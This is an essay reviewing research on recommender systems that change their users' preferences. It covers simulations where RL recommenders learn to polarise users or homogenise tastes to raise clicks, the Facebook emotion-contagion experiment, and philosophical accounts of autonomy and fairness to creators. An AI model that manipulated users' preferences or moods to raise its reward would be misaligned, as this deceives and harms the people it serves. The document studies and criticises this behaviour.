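A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when software starts to do the second. They distinguish an incentive that exists from one that the learning method can detect. A system that optimises for short-term results may be able to score much higher by changing its users without its learning method ever detecting that incentive.

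In one small experiment, a program plays a repeated game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Its objective counted only the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it hardly ever did. A second method trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the programs often learned to cooperate. Copies that had cooperated in the previous round were receiving their extra point when scores were compared, so the selection favoured cooperation even though each program's objective ignored future rounds.

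Engineers who keep whichever version of a system performs best might accidentally select for long-term influence on users. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection among copies in a toy news recommender. Showing an article at the top always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With selection among copies, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left, and the departure of the others registered as an improvement in the system's performance.

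Krueger and colleagues stress that the drift was built into the simulation, so the finding is only that the training method enlarged it, and only in systems that were already right more than 60% of the time. Rotating the programs among separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked as a countermeasure in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

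In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied systems designed to plan, using reinforcement learning. They traced a path in a causal diagram from recommendations, through the user's opinions, to the system's reward. They say that the system can learn "user tampering" if influencing her opinions would raise the reward. It exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it wouldn't have made if recommendations had no effect on her preferences.

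They tested this with five simulated users who each received 30 political articles. One of them, a "strong left" user, clicked on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on centrist or right-wing ones with probability 0.1. In the simulation, which drew on research about social media, partisan users became more partisan whenever they saw an article from the opposing side. The trained system learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter, it showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify the user. Then it showed the left-wing user mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on but which pushed her further left. In the second half, it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whom the articles couldn't polarise, what he already liked.

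A much simpler program, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. So the system had polarised its users for very little gain, yet it learned the same strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. They acknowledge that the simulation is highly simplified. The result also depends on opposing views making people more partisan. If opposing views moderated people instead, that strategy would stop working, though the system might well find another.

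### Putting a price on changing people

If planning gives a system an incentive to change users' preferences, a designer could penalise the system whenever those preferences shift. The designer would need to predict the shifts before releasing the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning to do this from old logs. They train a model on what users saw and chose, use it to infer how their preferences changed, and then simulate how the same users' preferences would change with a new recommender.

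They also need a standard for which changes are acceptable, and they choose two cautious ones: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random, which they call natural shifts. The penalised system gets credit for items that suit her present preferences and for items that would have suited her by those two standards.

The test simulated users whose choices became more predictable, and so easier to cater to, as their tastes moved towards certain regions. The scores below have no natural unit, but higher is better.

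| Score of the chosen items, judged by | Short-sighted system | Planning system | Planning system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning raised engagement by almost a third and produced feeds that users would have found worthless before their tastes changed. It drove nearly everyone's tastes to the same point. The short-sighted system pushed them the same way, but less strongly, so switching off planning doesn't stop a recommender from changing what users want. Carroll and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a recommender also chooses, knowingly or not, how its users will change.

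The penalty raises the lower two rows of the table, but it was almost certain to, because the researchers trained the system on the sum of all three rows. The top row, engagement, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30% compared with the unpenalised planner, which few companies would call slight, and 8% compared with the short-sighted system.

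The results held up fairly well when the researchers replaced the true model of the users with one learned from logs. The learned model still ranked the penalised planner above the unpenalised one, but it overrated the unpenalised planner, estimating its total over the three rows at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A company that relied on such a model might release a system that changes people more than the company expects. The method also assumes that the researchers know how preferences lead to clicks, which critics of engagement doubt.

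### What happens to real people

None of this work measures a deployed system. According to the 2022 paper, the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured", and its own setting was deliberately chosen so that planning would lead to manipulation. De Pasquale and colleagues describe planning systems as still largely experimental, though Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use them. The simulations show that an ordinary objective can give a system a reason to change its users and that standard training methods can lead it to do so, but they don't establish that this happens on TikTok or YouTube.

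Evidence from real people mostly concerns smaller effects. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three controlled laboratory experiments on whether a system's prediction of how much someone will like an item affects how much she then says she likes it. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The researchers were looking for anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Their 2019 paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, summarises the earlier findings as a significant influence on people's ratings and economic behaviour. The same researchers later compared personalised predictions with the average ratings that shops display, in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*.

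A rating given straight after a programme is not the same as a lasting taste. Someone who sees a programme labelled "4.5 stars, picked for you" and rates it 4 instead of 3 may have enjoyed it more, or may only have used the scale differently. Still, if the displayed prediction pulls her rating towards it, a system that learns from ratings will look more accurate than it is and will use its own prediction as evidence about her.

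The experiment that paid people to use their phones less comes closer to showing a change in wants, since they still used the apps less after the payments stopped. But it measured how much people used the apps, not how recommendations affected what they liked. A platform could test this by giving two random groups different rankings for six months, then offering both the same unranked selection for a week. If their choices still differed, the rankings had probably changed what they wanted, or at least what they believed about the items.

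### Which of her preferences should count?

Even perfect measurement would leave a problem, as the ten-round example shows. Assume, generously, that the click probabilities measure how much the user values each topic. By her first tastes, ten rounds of A are worth 6 to her and ten rounds of B are worth 4. By her later tastes, A is worth 3 and B is worth 9.

| Standard | A feed | B feed | Better feed |
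|---|---|---|---|
| First tastes | 6 | 4 | A |
| Later tastes | 3 | 9 | B |
| Tastes at each moment | 6 | 8 | B |
| Equal weight to first and later tastes | 4.5 | 6.5 | B |

A system judged by her first tastes gains nothing from her new enthusiasm for B, but Carroll and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that this can fail to protect her in several ways. Her "first" tastes are only the ones she had when somebody began to measure them. If an earlier feed had already converted her to B, the system would work to keep her there. It would also hold her to views she might have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot judged by what Charlie wanted in the first session would encourage that thinking.

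A system that serves someone's original preferences may have to change them. The paper uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him at it, even though he will hate the life once he is a poet.

The case for later preferences is that people usually know more afterwards. Someone who has seen both topics seems better placed to judge than someone who has seen one. But in this example, the user would end up approving of either feed. Ten rounds of A leave her tastes as they were, and she is glad that she got A, while ten rounds of B change her tastes so that she is glad that she got B. Her approval at the end is therefore no evidence of which feed was better. Satisfaction surveys have the same problem. They may pick up regret that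 a viewer feels the next morning, but they will miss regret that has faded because the feed has changed her.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about health than when it nags her. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, which would have horrified her earlier self.

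One could instead treat the earlier and later selves somewhat like two people and weigh their interests, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended an approach of this kind. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 to 4.5, and the first tastes would have to carry more than three-quarters of the weight for A to win. This approach at least takes both selves into account. But the result depends on comparing the strength of feelings that she never has at the same time. If we rescale both sets of tastes so that the preferred feed scores 1 and the other scores 0, equal weights give a tie. B won only because her later tastes are more intense, and the planning system was cultivating that very intensity. It also seems strange to give weight to the tastes of a self who will exist only if the system decides to create her.

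A more cautious rule would accept a system only if it does at least as well as having no system, by every set of preferences the user might come to have. Carroll and colleagues propose a version of this rule and admit that it often permits only doing nothing, as it does here. Suppose that without the system she would see A and B equally often. This mixture is worth 5 by her first tastes and 6 by her later ones. Showing more A would lower its value by her later tastes, and showing more B would lower its value by her first, so the rule forbids any change. Because the rule protects her by favouring whatever she would have seen without the system, it would also forbid B if she would otherwise have seen only A, and forbid A if she would otherwise have seen only B.

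### Would she approve of the change?

All these standards are based on how much she likes A and B. They leave out whether she wants to become someone who likes B, which is a second-order desire. A person can find opera dull and wish that she loved it, or enjoy celebrity quarrels and wish that she didn't. The numbers in the example could describe either person. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about a system that might turn a man into a conspiracy theorist. They can make the same influence look desirable by changing the story but not the mathematics.

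Asking for a user's considered approval adds information that click probabilities leave out. If she says she would like to get into opera, a system that shows her arias she doesn't yet enjoy is helping her. Carroll and colleagues note that their formal model cannot directly represent such wishes, and suggest that future models let people evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another.

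A user's approval doesn't settle whether a system was right to change what she wants. Before it leads her to love opera, she may have no idea what loving opera is like, and afterwards her approval may itself be a result of the change. Appealing to her informed preferences instead requires someone to work out what they are, and a platform has a strong incentive to conclude that an ideally rational user would want more of its videos.

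One way to judge a change in what someone wants is to look at how it came about. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's contentment is a poor reason for keeping the grapes out of his reach.

A feed can do the same to its users by controlling what they see. In the 2022 simulation, the users themselves move towards whatever tastes are convenient given what they expect the system to show them. If the late-night viewer stops wanting company after months of seeing nothing on her screen to suggest that it was available, her new preference for solitude looks a lot like the fox's opinion of the grapes. The same preference would look different if she had gone to the choir and the pub quiz, disliked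 both, and decided that she prefers evenings alone.

Adapting isn't always suspect. Someone who loses her hearing and comes to love painting has adjusted to what she can get, but it would be absurd to discount that love. However, nobody caused her loss in order to profit from her new preference, whereas a recommender may withhold an option for that reason. One practical test is to put the lost option back. The fox would probably eat the grapes if somebody handed them to him. If a user keeps choosing B after seeing plenty of A again, that is some reason to take her preference for B seriously. It isn't proof, because the user in the ten-round example has really lost her taste for A and would also pass the test.

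### Don't teachers do this as well?

Teachers, friends and novels change what people want, and our lives would be worse without them. A music teacher may start a pupil on pieces he finds boring because she expects him to love them in a year. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, she is exploiting user tampering, since she would choose other pieces if these had no effect on his taste. So we can use the definition to identify influence on preferences, but not to show that the influence is wrong. Krueger and colleagues recognise this, saying that nobody should try to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues add that changing the user may be the main purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

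Consent explains only part of the difference. The pupil signed up to learn music, whereas the late-night viewer only opened an app. But small children don't choose their teachers, and nobody consents in advance to the film that makes them want to change careers. The teacher's motives aren't always pure either. If she charges by the lesson, she profits when a pupil grows attached to the violin.

The difference lies more in what the teacher and the system respond to. A decent teacher who saw her pupil growing miserable would change the pieces or suggest that he stop, even if she lost the income. She can also explain what she hopes he will come to hear in the music, and he can tell her that he doesn't hear it. A system that maximises clicks over ten rounds responds only to clicks. It would be as likely to make the user fond of conspiracy theories as of opera if both raised B to 0.9, so a good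 result would be luck from the user's point of view.

Changing what someone wants is therefore not wrong in itself, and a feed that happens to give a bored teenager a passion for astronomy has not harmed him. The stronger complaint is against a company that knows its system can change people, has no evidence that the changes are good for them, and lets the system's objective determine how they change. The late-night viewer could make that complaint even if she has come to like her evenings alone. Whether those evenings still express who she is, or only what the feed has made of her, is a question about her autonomy.

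## Can a monitored and predicted user still choose freely?

A feed has to monitor the late-night viewer to pick videos for her. She probably knows that the app records her likes, but it may record much more. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) lists cursor movements, reading time and physical location among the data Facebook has used, along with records from partner websites. Burr and colleagues write that many businesses have experimented with tracking eye movements and keystrokes, and that companies can buy records of people's offline lives from data brokers.

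Monitoring a user can reveal things she meant to keep private, and it may give the company some control over what she chooses.

### Working out what she never disclosed

In a hypothetical app, 10% of users are lonely, and the company has surveyed some volunteers to find out which of them are. The volunteers' records show that lonely users linger on a video about loneliness on 30% of nights, and other users on 10%. Each night a user lingers therefore triples the odds that she is lonely.

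| Nights of lingering in a row | Odds that she is lonely | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 81 to 9 | 90% |

After four nights, the company could be 90% sure that she is lonely, which she has never told anyone. The calculation overstates the certainty because it treats each night as independent evidence, but a psychology student writing an essay about loneliness would linger every night too. Even if the 90% is right, one in ten people with the same record is not lonely, and the app may treat them as if they were.

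A recommender can act on such a pattern without having a category called "lonely". Brown describes how Black Netflix users reported in 2018 that the service seemed to choose films for them by race. Netflix's system selected for whatever predicted engagement, and grouping by race emerged as a side effect. A system may also group people by traits that mean nothing to them, such as having recently bought a novelty sweater.

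Agreeing to data collection is therefore different from agreeing to what a company infers from the data. The late-night viewer may have accepted that the app records what she watches. To agree to the inference, she would have to know what her viewing reveals once the company combines it with everyone else's, and the company may not know that until it has trained a model. Declining the survey doesn't protect her either, because the company can use the volunteers' answers to interpret her behaviour.

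A user rarely finds out what a company has inferred about her, so she can seldom correct it. People also draw conclusions about each other without asking, as when a barman sees that a regular is lonely, but the regular can see the barman looking at him and can correct him. According to an internal Facebook document leaked in 2017 and discussed by Graff, the company could detect when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements, but a 14-year-old who agreed to share her posts had hardly agreed to let strangers detect her feelings.

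The UK government's *Landscape Summary Online Targeting* quotes a warning from the legal scholar Paul Schwartz that the more others know about someone, the easier she is to control. That is plausible, but prediction alone doesn't make anyone unfree. A diner still chooses the soup even if her friend knows she will order it. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, rely on accounts of autonomy that allow a choice to be someone's own even if earlier events fully determined it. On such accounts, the threat to autonomy comes from what the predictor does with the prediction.

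### The Facebook emotion experiment

A company that monitors its users can also run experiments on them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the classic case, a Facebook experiment that Yeung discusses. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between friends who aren't face to face. Software hid a share of friends' posts containing a positive word from some users, and a share of those containing a negative word from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden from a given view of the feed, though it stayed on the friend's own page. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

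The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. The table shows how much their share of all the words in those posts changed, in percentage points.

| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

In Kramer and colleagues' Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations, which would move the median person to about the 51st percentile. The experiment measured only what people wrote, which may not reflect their moods. Someone who plays down her holiday because her friends seem gloomy may be as cheerful as before. Kramer and colleagues argue that copying can't fully explain the results, since hiding negative posts also led people to write more positive words, but tact could explain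 that too. They add that at Facebook's size, even their smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

The paper caused an outcry, mostly about consent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) argued that this falls short of the Common Rule, the US federal standard for research on human subjects. *Facebook Added 'Research' To User Agreement 4 Months After Emotion Manipulation Study* (Currier, 2014) quoted press coverage reporting that the policy didn't mention research until the May after the study. The paper's only condition for inclusion was that people viewed Facebook in English, so the sample may well have included people who were depressed.

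It was unclear which institution was responsible for checking the experiment's ethics. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its review programme didn't cover the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. A spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that the Cornell researchers had only taken part in initial discussions and analysed the results, but the paper lists all three authors as having designed the research. Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was still concerned that its practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

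Some experts defended Facebook, including Meslin, who warned in Relias Media's *Special Report* that virtually every social platform was probably doing something similar, and that attacking Facebook could lead companies to hide such research. This is a fair point, since a company that changes its ranking without checking how people feel afterwards shows them no more respect than one that checks. But Facebook could have asked for volunteers. Researchers, including Kramer, had also found a way to study the same question without altering anyone's feed. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) showed that rain in one city affected the emotional content of posts by friends in cities where it wasn't raining.

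Bonicalzi and colleagues draw a distinction that helps explain why such a tiny effect made people so angry. Descriptive autonomy is a person's ability to govern herself, while normative autonomy is her right to have others treat her as someone with that ability. An online scam that fools nobody violates the right without damaging the ability. Similarly, hiding a few cheerful posts hardly reduced anyone's ability to govern herself, but it used people in a test without asking them, when they could have been asked.

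### Why users can't compare notes

A user whose friends' cheerful posts had vanished from her Facebook feed would probably have thought her friends were having a bad week. To notice that Facebook was hiding the posts, she would have needed to see what it was showing other people. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that this isolation makes users easier to harm. They write about advertising, but say the problem extends to any system that personalises what people see.

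Readers of a printed newspaper all see the same advertisements. A teacher may notice one that exploits teenagers' worries about their bodies and complain, even though it would never have fooled her. A financial adviser may likewise complain about an advertisement for a fraudulent tax scheme. Passengers on the London Underground complained to the regulator about a poster they thought promoted an unhealthy body image, an example that the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* takes from an article on targeted advertising. Online, the teacher may never see what a platform shows her pupils. Milano and colleagues call the loss of this shared view "epistemic fragmentation".

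A varied feed wouldn't solve this problem, because a person can have one and still have no idea what anyone else sees. Greater awareness wouldn't solve it either, since the people an advertisement exploits may not realise it, or may like it. Privacy can even be an obstacle. Journalists at The Markup planned to pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that recorded what platforms showed them, but Milano and colleagues report that Facebook moved to shut the project down on privacy grounds.

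Isolation can also make it harder for someone to understand her own situation. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "hermeneutical injustice" when people can't make sense of an experience because they lack the shared concepts for it, as with sexual harassment before it had a name. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that fragmentation can have this effect wherever software profiles people, including in healthcare and insurance. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026) applies the idea to advertising, arguing that personalisation separates people in similar situations, which makes it harder for them to recognise a common harm. A thousand women might each think the app shows her the videos about loneliness because of something about her, but if they compared feeds, they would discover that it shows them to anyone awake at that hour.

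Many users post screenshots and swap stories. This helps most with striking items, such as a bizarre advertisement, and much less with a gradual change in the order of a feed, which looks normal on any one day.

### What makes a choice her own?

Philosophers broadly agree that autonomy is the ability to govern oneself, but they disagree about what that requires. On procedural accounts, as Burr and colleagues describe them, whether a choice is autonomous depends on the thinking that leads to it. The best-known account of this kind, by Harry Frankfurt, is based on second-order desires, such as wishing not to want another video. On his view, people act autonomously when they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. In Frankfurt's example, an addict who takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it is not acting autonomously.

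By this standard, watching a fortieth video can be a free choice for one viewer but not for another. A nurse who loves her hour of videos after a late shift is acting on a desire she wants to have, while a late-night viewer who hates the habit is acting on one she would rather not have.

Graff objects that someone's desires may agree with each other only because other people have shaped them. The usual example is a wife who gladly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she was raised to. Some philosophers therefore add a condition on how a person acquired her desires. Others rule out certain choices, such as selling oneself into slavery. Frankfurt's account faces the same difficulty when a feed has changed what a user wants.

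Relational accounts make freedom depend on whether a person's social and material circumstances give her real opportunities to act differently. They make better sense of the students in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues who used TikTok but would have paid to have it gone from campus. Such a student may feel no inner conflict about using it, but her alternatives are poor. The risk is that a critic can use these accounts to call someone unfree even when she has thought carefully about her life and likes it.

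### Second-order desires and self-knowledge

Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires "by design", because they learn from behaviour, and behaviour doesn't show which desires a person endorses. In Brown's example, a user skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or watched it because he hated it. Or his wife may have started talking to him. The system records twelve seconds in every case and is likely to recommend similar videos.

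The example shows that the system can't tell whether it is frustrating him, but not that it is doing so. Many people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues did not want to change how much they used their phones. Some behaviour also reveals second-order desires. Someone who sets a time limit on an app, or deletes it, is acting on a view about her own desires, and a platform could learn from that. Brown's charge is more convincing against systems that rely heavily on dwell time.

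Brown also thinks that recommendations can make people more authentic by helping them understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". Friends and relatives often see things in us that we have missed, and Brown suggests that a recommender can do something similar.

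The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms to find out what they feel give up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that House used the algorithm's suggestions to ask herself a question that only she could answer, and didn't accept any of them on trust.

However, the suggestions may rest on something that has nothing to do with her. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with conservative religious content because she lives in a heavily Muslim part of London. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her family. The late-night viewer might correctly realise from her feed that she is lonely and ring her sister, but the psychology student could wrongly draw the same conclusion from the same feed.

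Explaining to users why an item appeared would help with this, but giving them more control over the feed might not, because House probably would not have asked for a sapphic playlist.

### When is a risk to autonomy wrong?

Bonicalzi and colleagues see three ways in which recommenders can threaten autonomy:

- Manipulation and deception, including hidden influence, can lead people to act on motives that they would reject if they had time to think.
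- Sorting users into categories can reshape their identity. Someone may come to see herself as a keen follower of celebrity news because the system kept treating her as one.
- Recommendations can damage knowledge and critical thinking. They may spread enticing falsehoods, or show people so much of the same that they get little practice in dealing with disagreement.

They are concerned about systematic steering that exploits people's weaknesses to serve someone else's interests. They don't claim that anyone was ever free from outside influence.

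Graff proposes that, other things being equal, such influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. This test avoids having to establish anyone's intentions, and it treats the wrong as a kind of negligence, like exposing tenants to asbestos.

Graff holds that an autonomous person can act for good reasons that fit her wider commitments. In Graff's main example, Alice wants to spend her free evenings learning French. A fictional platform called Sharely shows her party photos from her friends until she feels dissatisfied with her life, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. Nobody has lied to her, and a concert is a good reason to go out. But if this keeps happening, her evenings will depend less on her own plans than on the moods Sharely has learned to use. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite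 her at the same moment, he would have done nothing wrong, because he couldn't have known what state she was in.

Friends, shop windows and boredom also keep people from learning French, so comparing feeds to asbestos requires evidence that feeds add to this ordinary risk. Graff argues that they do, because they can detect a person's passing moods and exploit them without restraint, but offers the examples as illustrations rather than proof. The phone experiment gives some support, since many people used apps more than they wanted to, but it didn't isolate the effect of ranking. Plans also aren't always worth protecting. Alice may be learning French only because she thinks she should, and the concerts may be how she discovers that she would rather join a band. Graff accepts that an autonomous person can revise her commitments, but that possibility makes the harm difficult to identify from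 outside.

### Freer or better off?

A recommendation can make someone freer without making her better off, and the reverse. Burr and colleagues ask whether a nudge promotes or restricts the user's autonomy, and whether it raises or lowers her utility. "Utility" here means how well the result serves her, not the number that the system maximises. The two questions give four combinations, and in these invented examples each recommendation reaches the late-night viewer at half past midnight.

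| | Better for her | Worse for her |
|---|---|---|
| More autonomy | The app puts three videos she saved on Sunday at the top, with their lengths. She watches the shortest and goes to bed. | The app suggests that she ignore its picks and browse the full catalogue. She searches for an hour and finds nothing she likes. |
| Less autonomy | Without telling her, the app recommends only dull videos. She gets bored and falls asleep. | A thumbnail promises an interview that isn't in the video. She stays up looking for it. |

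A company that judged success by time on the app would prefer both results in the right-hand column.

The dull videos are the hardest to judge. They do her good, but they work without involving her in the decision, on the assumption that she wants the outcome. Burr and colleagues contrast defaults of this sort with nudges that inform people or prompt them to think. They also quote Cass Sunstein's observation that some nudges help people who have chosen not to choose. If she had asked the app on Sunday to show her dull videos after midnight, the same videos would carry out her own decision, and few people would say they made her less free.

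### Does a filter help people choose?

Defenders of recommenders can reply that nobody chooses freely from a million videos. Reading the titles of even 500 candidates, at five seconds each, would take over 40 minutes. Bonicalzi and colleagues agree that people with little time and attention may make choices that better fit their goals once a filter has removed irrelevant options. They also reject the idea that autonomous people must do all their own research. Relying on a trustworthy expert is a way of responding to reasons, and people who dismiss all experts to stay independent may end up with false beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat.

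This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that autonomy means choosing without help. But it defends filters in general, and many of them, such as a librarian's recommendations, need far less surveillance than a feed does. To defend its own filter, a company would have to show that the filter removes what is irrelevant to the user's aims, not merely what is unlikely to hold her attention.

The user also needs a way to tell when a filter stops deserving her trust. She can test a restaurant critic's review by eating the meal and talking to other people who read it, and she can test the app's recipes by cooking them. When she watches the app's videos at one in the morning, she can't see what the app left out or what it shows anyone else, and she is probably too tired to ask whether the videos are doing her any good.

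## How should the interests of people other than the user count?

A feed could give the late-night viewer exactly what she wants, with her agreement, and still treat other people badly. The person who made the videos about loneliness may depend on the feed for a living, while someone else made a better video that the system has never shown to anyone. One of the videos may show a man crying on a train who didn't agree to be filmed. If thousands of viewers conclude from their feeds that hardly anyone has friends, they may become warier of strangers, including people who have never opened the app.

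### Who else has a stake?

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, divide the parties into four groups:

- Users receive the recommendations.
- Providers supply the items. They include musicians, hotels and sellers, whose income can depend on how often the system recommends them.
- The platform has interests of its own, such as staying in business. A dating app may lose two customers when it finds them a perfect match.
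- Society bears the side effects, as when a popular recommended route disturbs a wildlife reserve.

The groups overlap, since everyone on a dating app is both a user and an item. The man on the train would presumably belong to society, but his complaint differs from the public's because he can say that the platform wronged him in particular, even if the public loses nothing.

Milano and colleagues object that considering only the user hides trade-offs that platforms already make. Online shops, for example, often promote slow-selling products above products the customer would probably like more. This is a bias if only the customer counts, but if the shop's interests count too, it is a choice that people can examine and dispute. A film service makes a similar trade-off when it recommends a new film to find out who likes it. The first viewers risk disliking the film, and later viewers get better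 recommendations.

### The recommender as a social planner

When a system serves several groups, someone has to decide how to weigh their interests. Milano and colleagues find that the usual method comes from neoclassical welfare economics, and so relies on its assumption that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. The recommender then acts like the economist's "social planner", because it affects who gets what.

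The main example is Spotify, which pooled its subscription money and divided it among artists in proportion to how often people played their tracks. Suppose two subscribers pay £10 each and Spotify takes no cut. One plays only a pop star, 90 times, and the other plays only a cellist, 10 times. The star gets £18 and the cellist £2, although the cellist's listener paid half the money. If recommendations then raise the pop fan's plays to 190, the cellist's income falls to £1, even though her listener still plays her 10 times.

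Milano and colleagues consider several objections to this approach. Some are that preferences can be mistaken or shaped by the system itself, and that a "user" may be a family sharing a Netflix account, so satisfying that user's preferences may satisfy no one in the family. They reply that recommenders designed only for the user have the same problems, and that the remedy is to audit the systems and explain their recommendations. This shows that considering other people's interests is no worse than considering only the user's, but mistakes can now do more harm. If a company overestimates how much viewers want the train video, it will also overestimate what it may impose on the man in it.

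Another objection is that nobody can list everyone a recommendation affects. For example, recommending a song might eventually change which music is fashionable. Milano and colleagues accept this but say that designers should decide whose interests to count, justify that choice and leave it open to challenge, as economists do.

It is also hard to compare a listener's enjoyment with a cellist's need to pay rent. They answer this objection more convincingly, pointing out that a shop promoting slow sellers has already made such a comparison without disclosing it.

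The analysis covers only consequences, because designers find these easier to build into software, but it explicitly does not endorse consequentialism. This is a significant limit because it leaves out rights.

### The same videos under three rules

An imaginary app has one viewer and two creators, a successful comedian and a newcomer who has no other income. Her only popular video shows her neighbour singing in his kitchen. She filmed him through the window without telling him. The figures are invented and show how well off each person would be on a common scale.

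| Ranking | Viewer | Comedian | Newcomer | Neighbour | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedian first, kitchen video second | 9 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 24 | 2 |
| Kitchen video first, comedian second | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Comedian only | 8 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 23 | 1 |

Someone who wants the largest sum of benefits would put the comedian first and the kitchen video second. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would put the kitchen video first, because the newcomer needs the income and the neighbour is only mildly embarrassed. But if people have a right not to appear in videos secretly filmed in their homes, the app is permitted to show only the comedian, even though this leaves the newcomer worse off than anyone would be under either of the other rankings.

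The totals depend on the scale used for each person's figures and on the size of the audience. If the newcomer's figures were twice as large, the totals would be 26, 27 and 24, and the kitchen video would go first. With a thousand viewers like this one, the totals would be 9,015, 7,015 and 8,015, and the other three people would hardly affect them. A big enough audience could even outweigh a serious harm to the neighbour, which is the kind of result that rights are meant to prevent. Strict priority to the worst off has the opposite problem, because it would still put the kitchen video first if a million viewers each lost 2 points.

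It seems sensible to apply the privacy rule first and then weigh benefits among the remaining rankings. The newcomer can fairly ask for a chance to find an audience, but not one she gets by filming her neighbour.

### A fair share of attention

In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, Lazar asks what claim new creators have to attention. Posting a video costs almost nothing, so creators compete for attention, and platforms largely decide who gets it. Lazar argues that dividing a scarce good like attention among moral equals is a matter of justice.

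Theories of free expression are of limited help here because they mostly concern when to leave speakers alone. A platform always influences communication, since any design makes some ways of communicating easier than others. Lazar compares a platform to an authority that chooses a community's language and can revise it at will. Even if this authority never silenced anyone, it would need some idea of what the language was for.

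According to Lazar, communication serves several interests. Individuals want others to acknowledge them, talk with them and treat them as equals. They also communicate to learn, cooperate, find a community and have fun. The public has a shared interest in what Lazar calls civic robustness, its ability to come together and hold powerful people and institutions to account.

Lazar doesn't want platforms simply to maximise these goods, because equals have a claim to fair treatment even when unfairness would produce more. The principles for dividing attention draw on the philosopher John Rawls:

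- Speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach an audience. As with jobs, the result may depend on talent and effort, but not on morally irrelevant facts about the speaker.
- Audiences in marginalised groups should not be served worse because of their position in society.
- The burdens should be fair too. A platform that relies on people to block their own abusers leaves the work to the victims.

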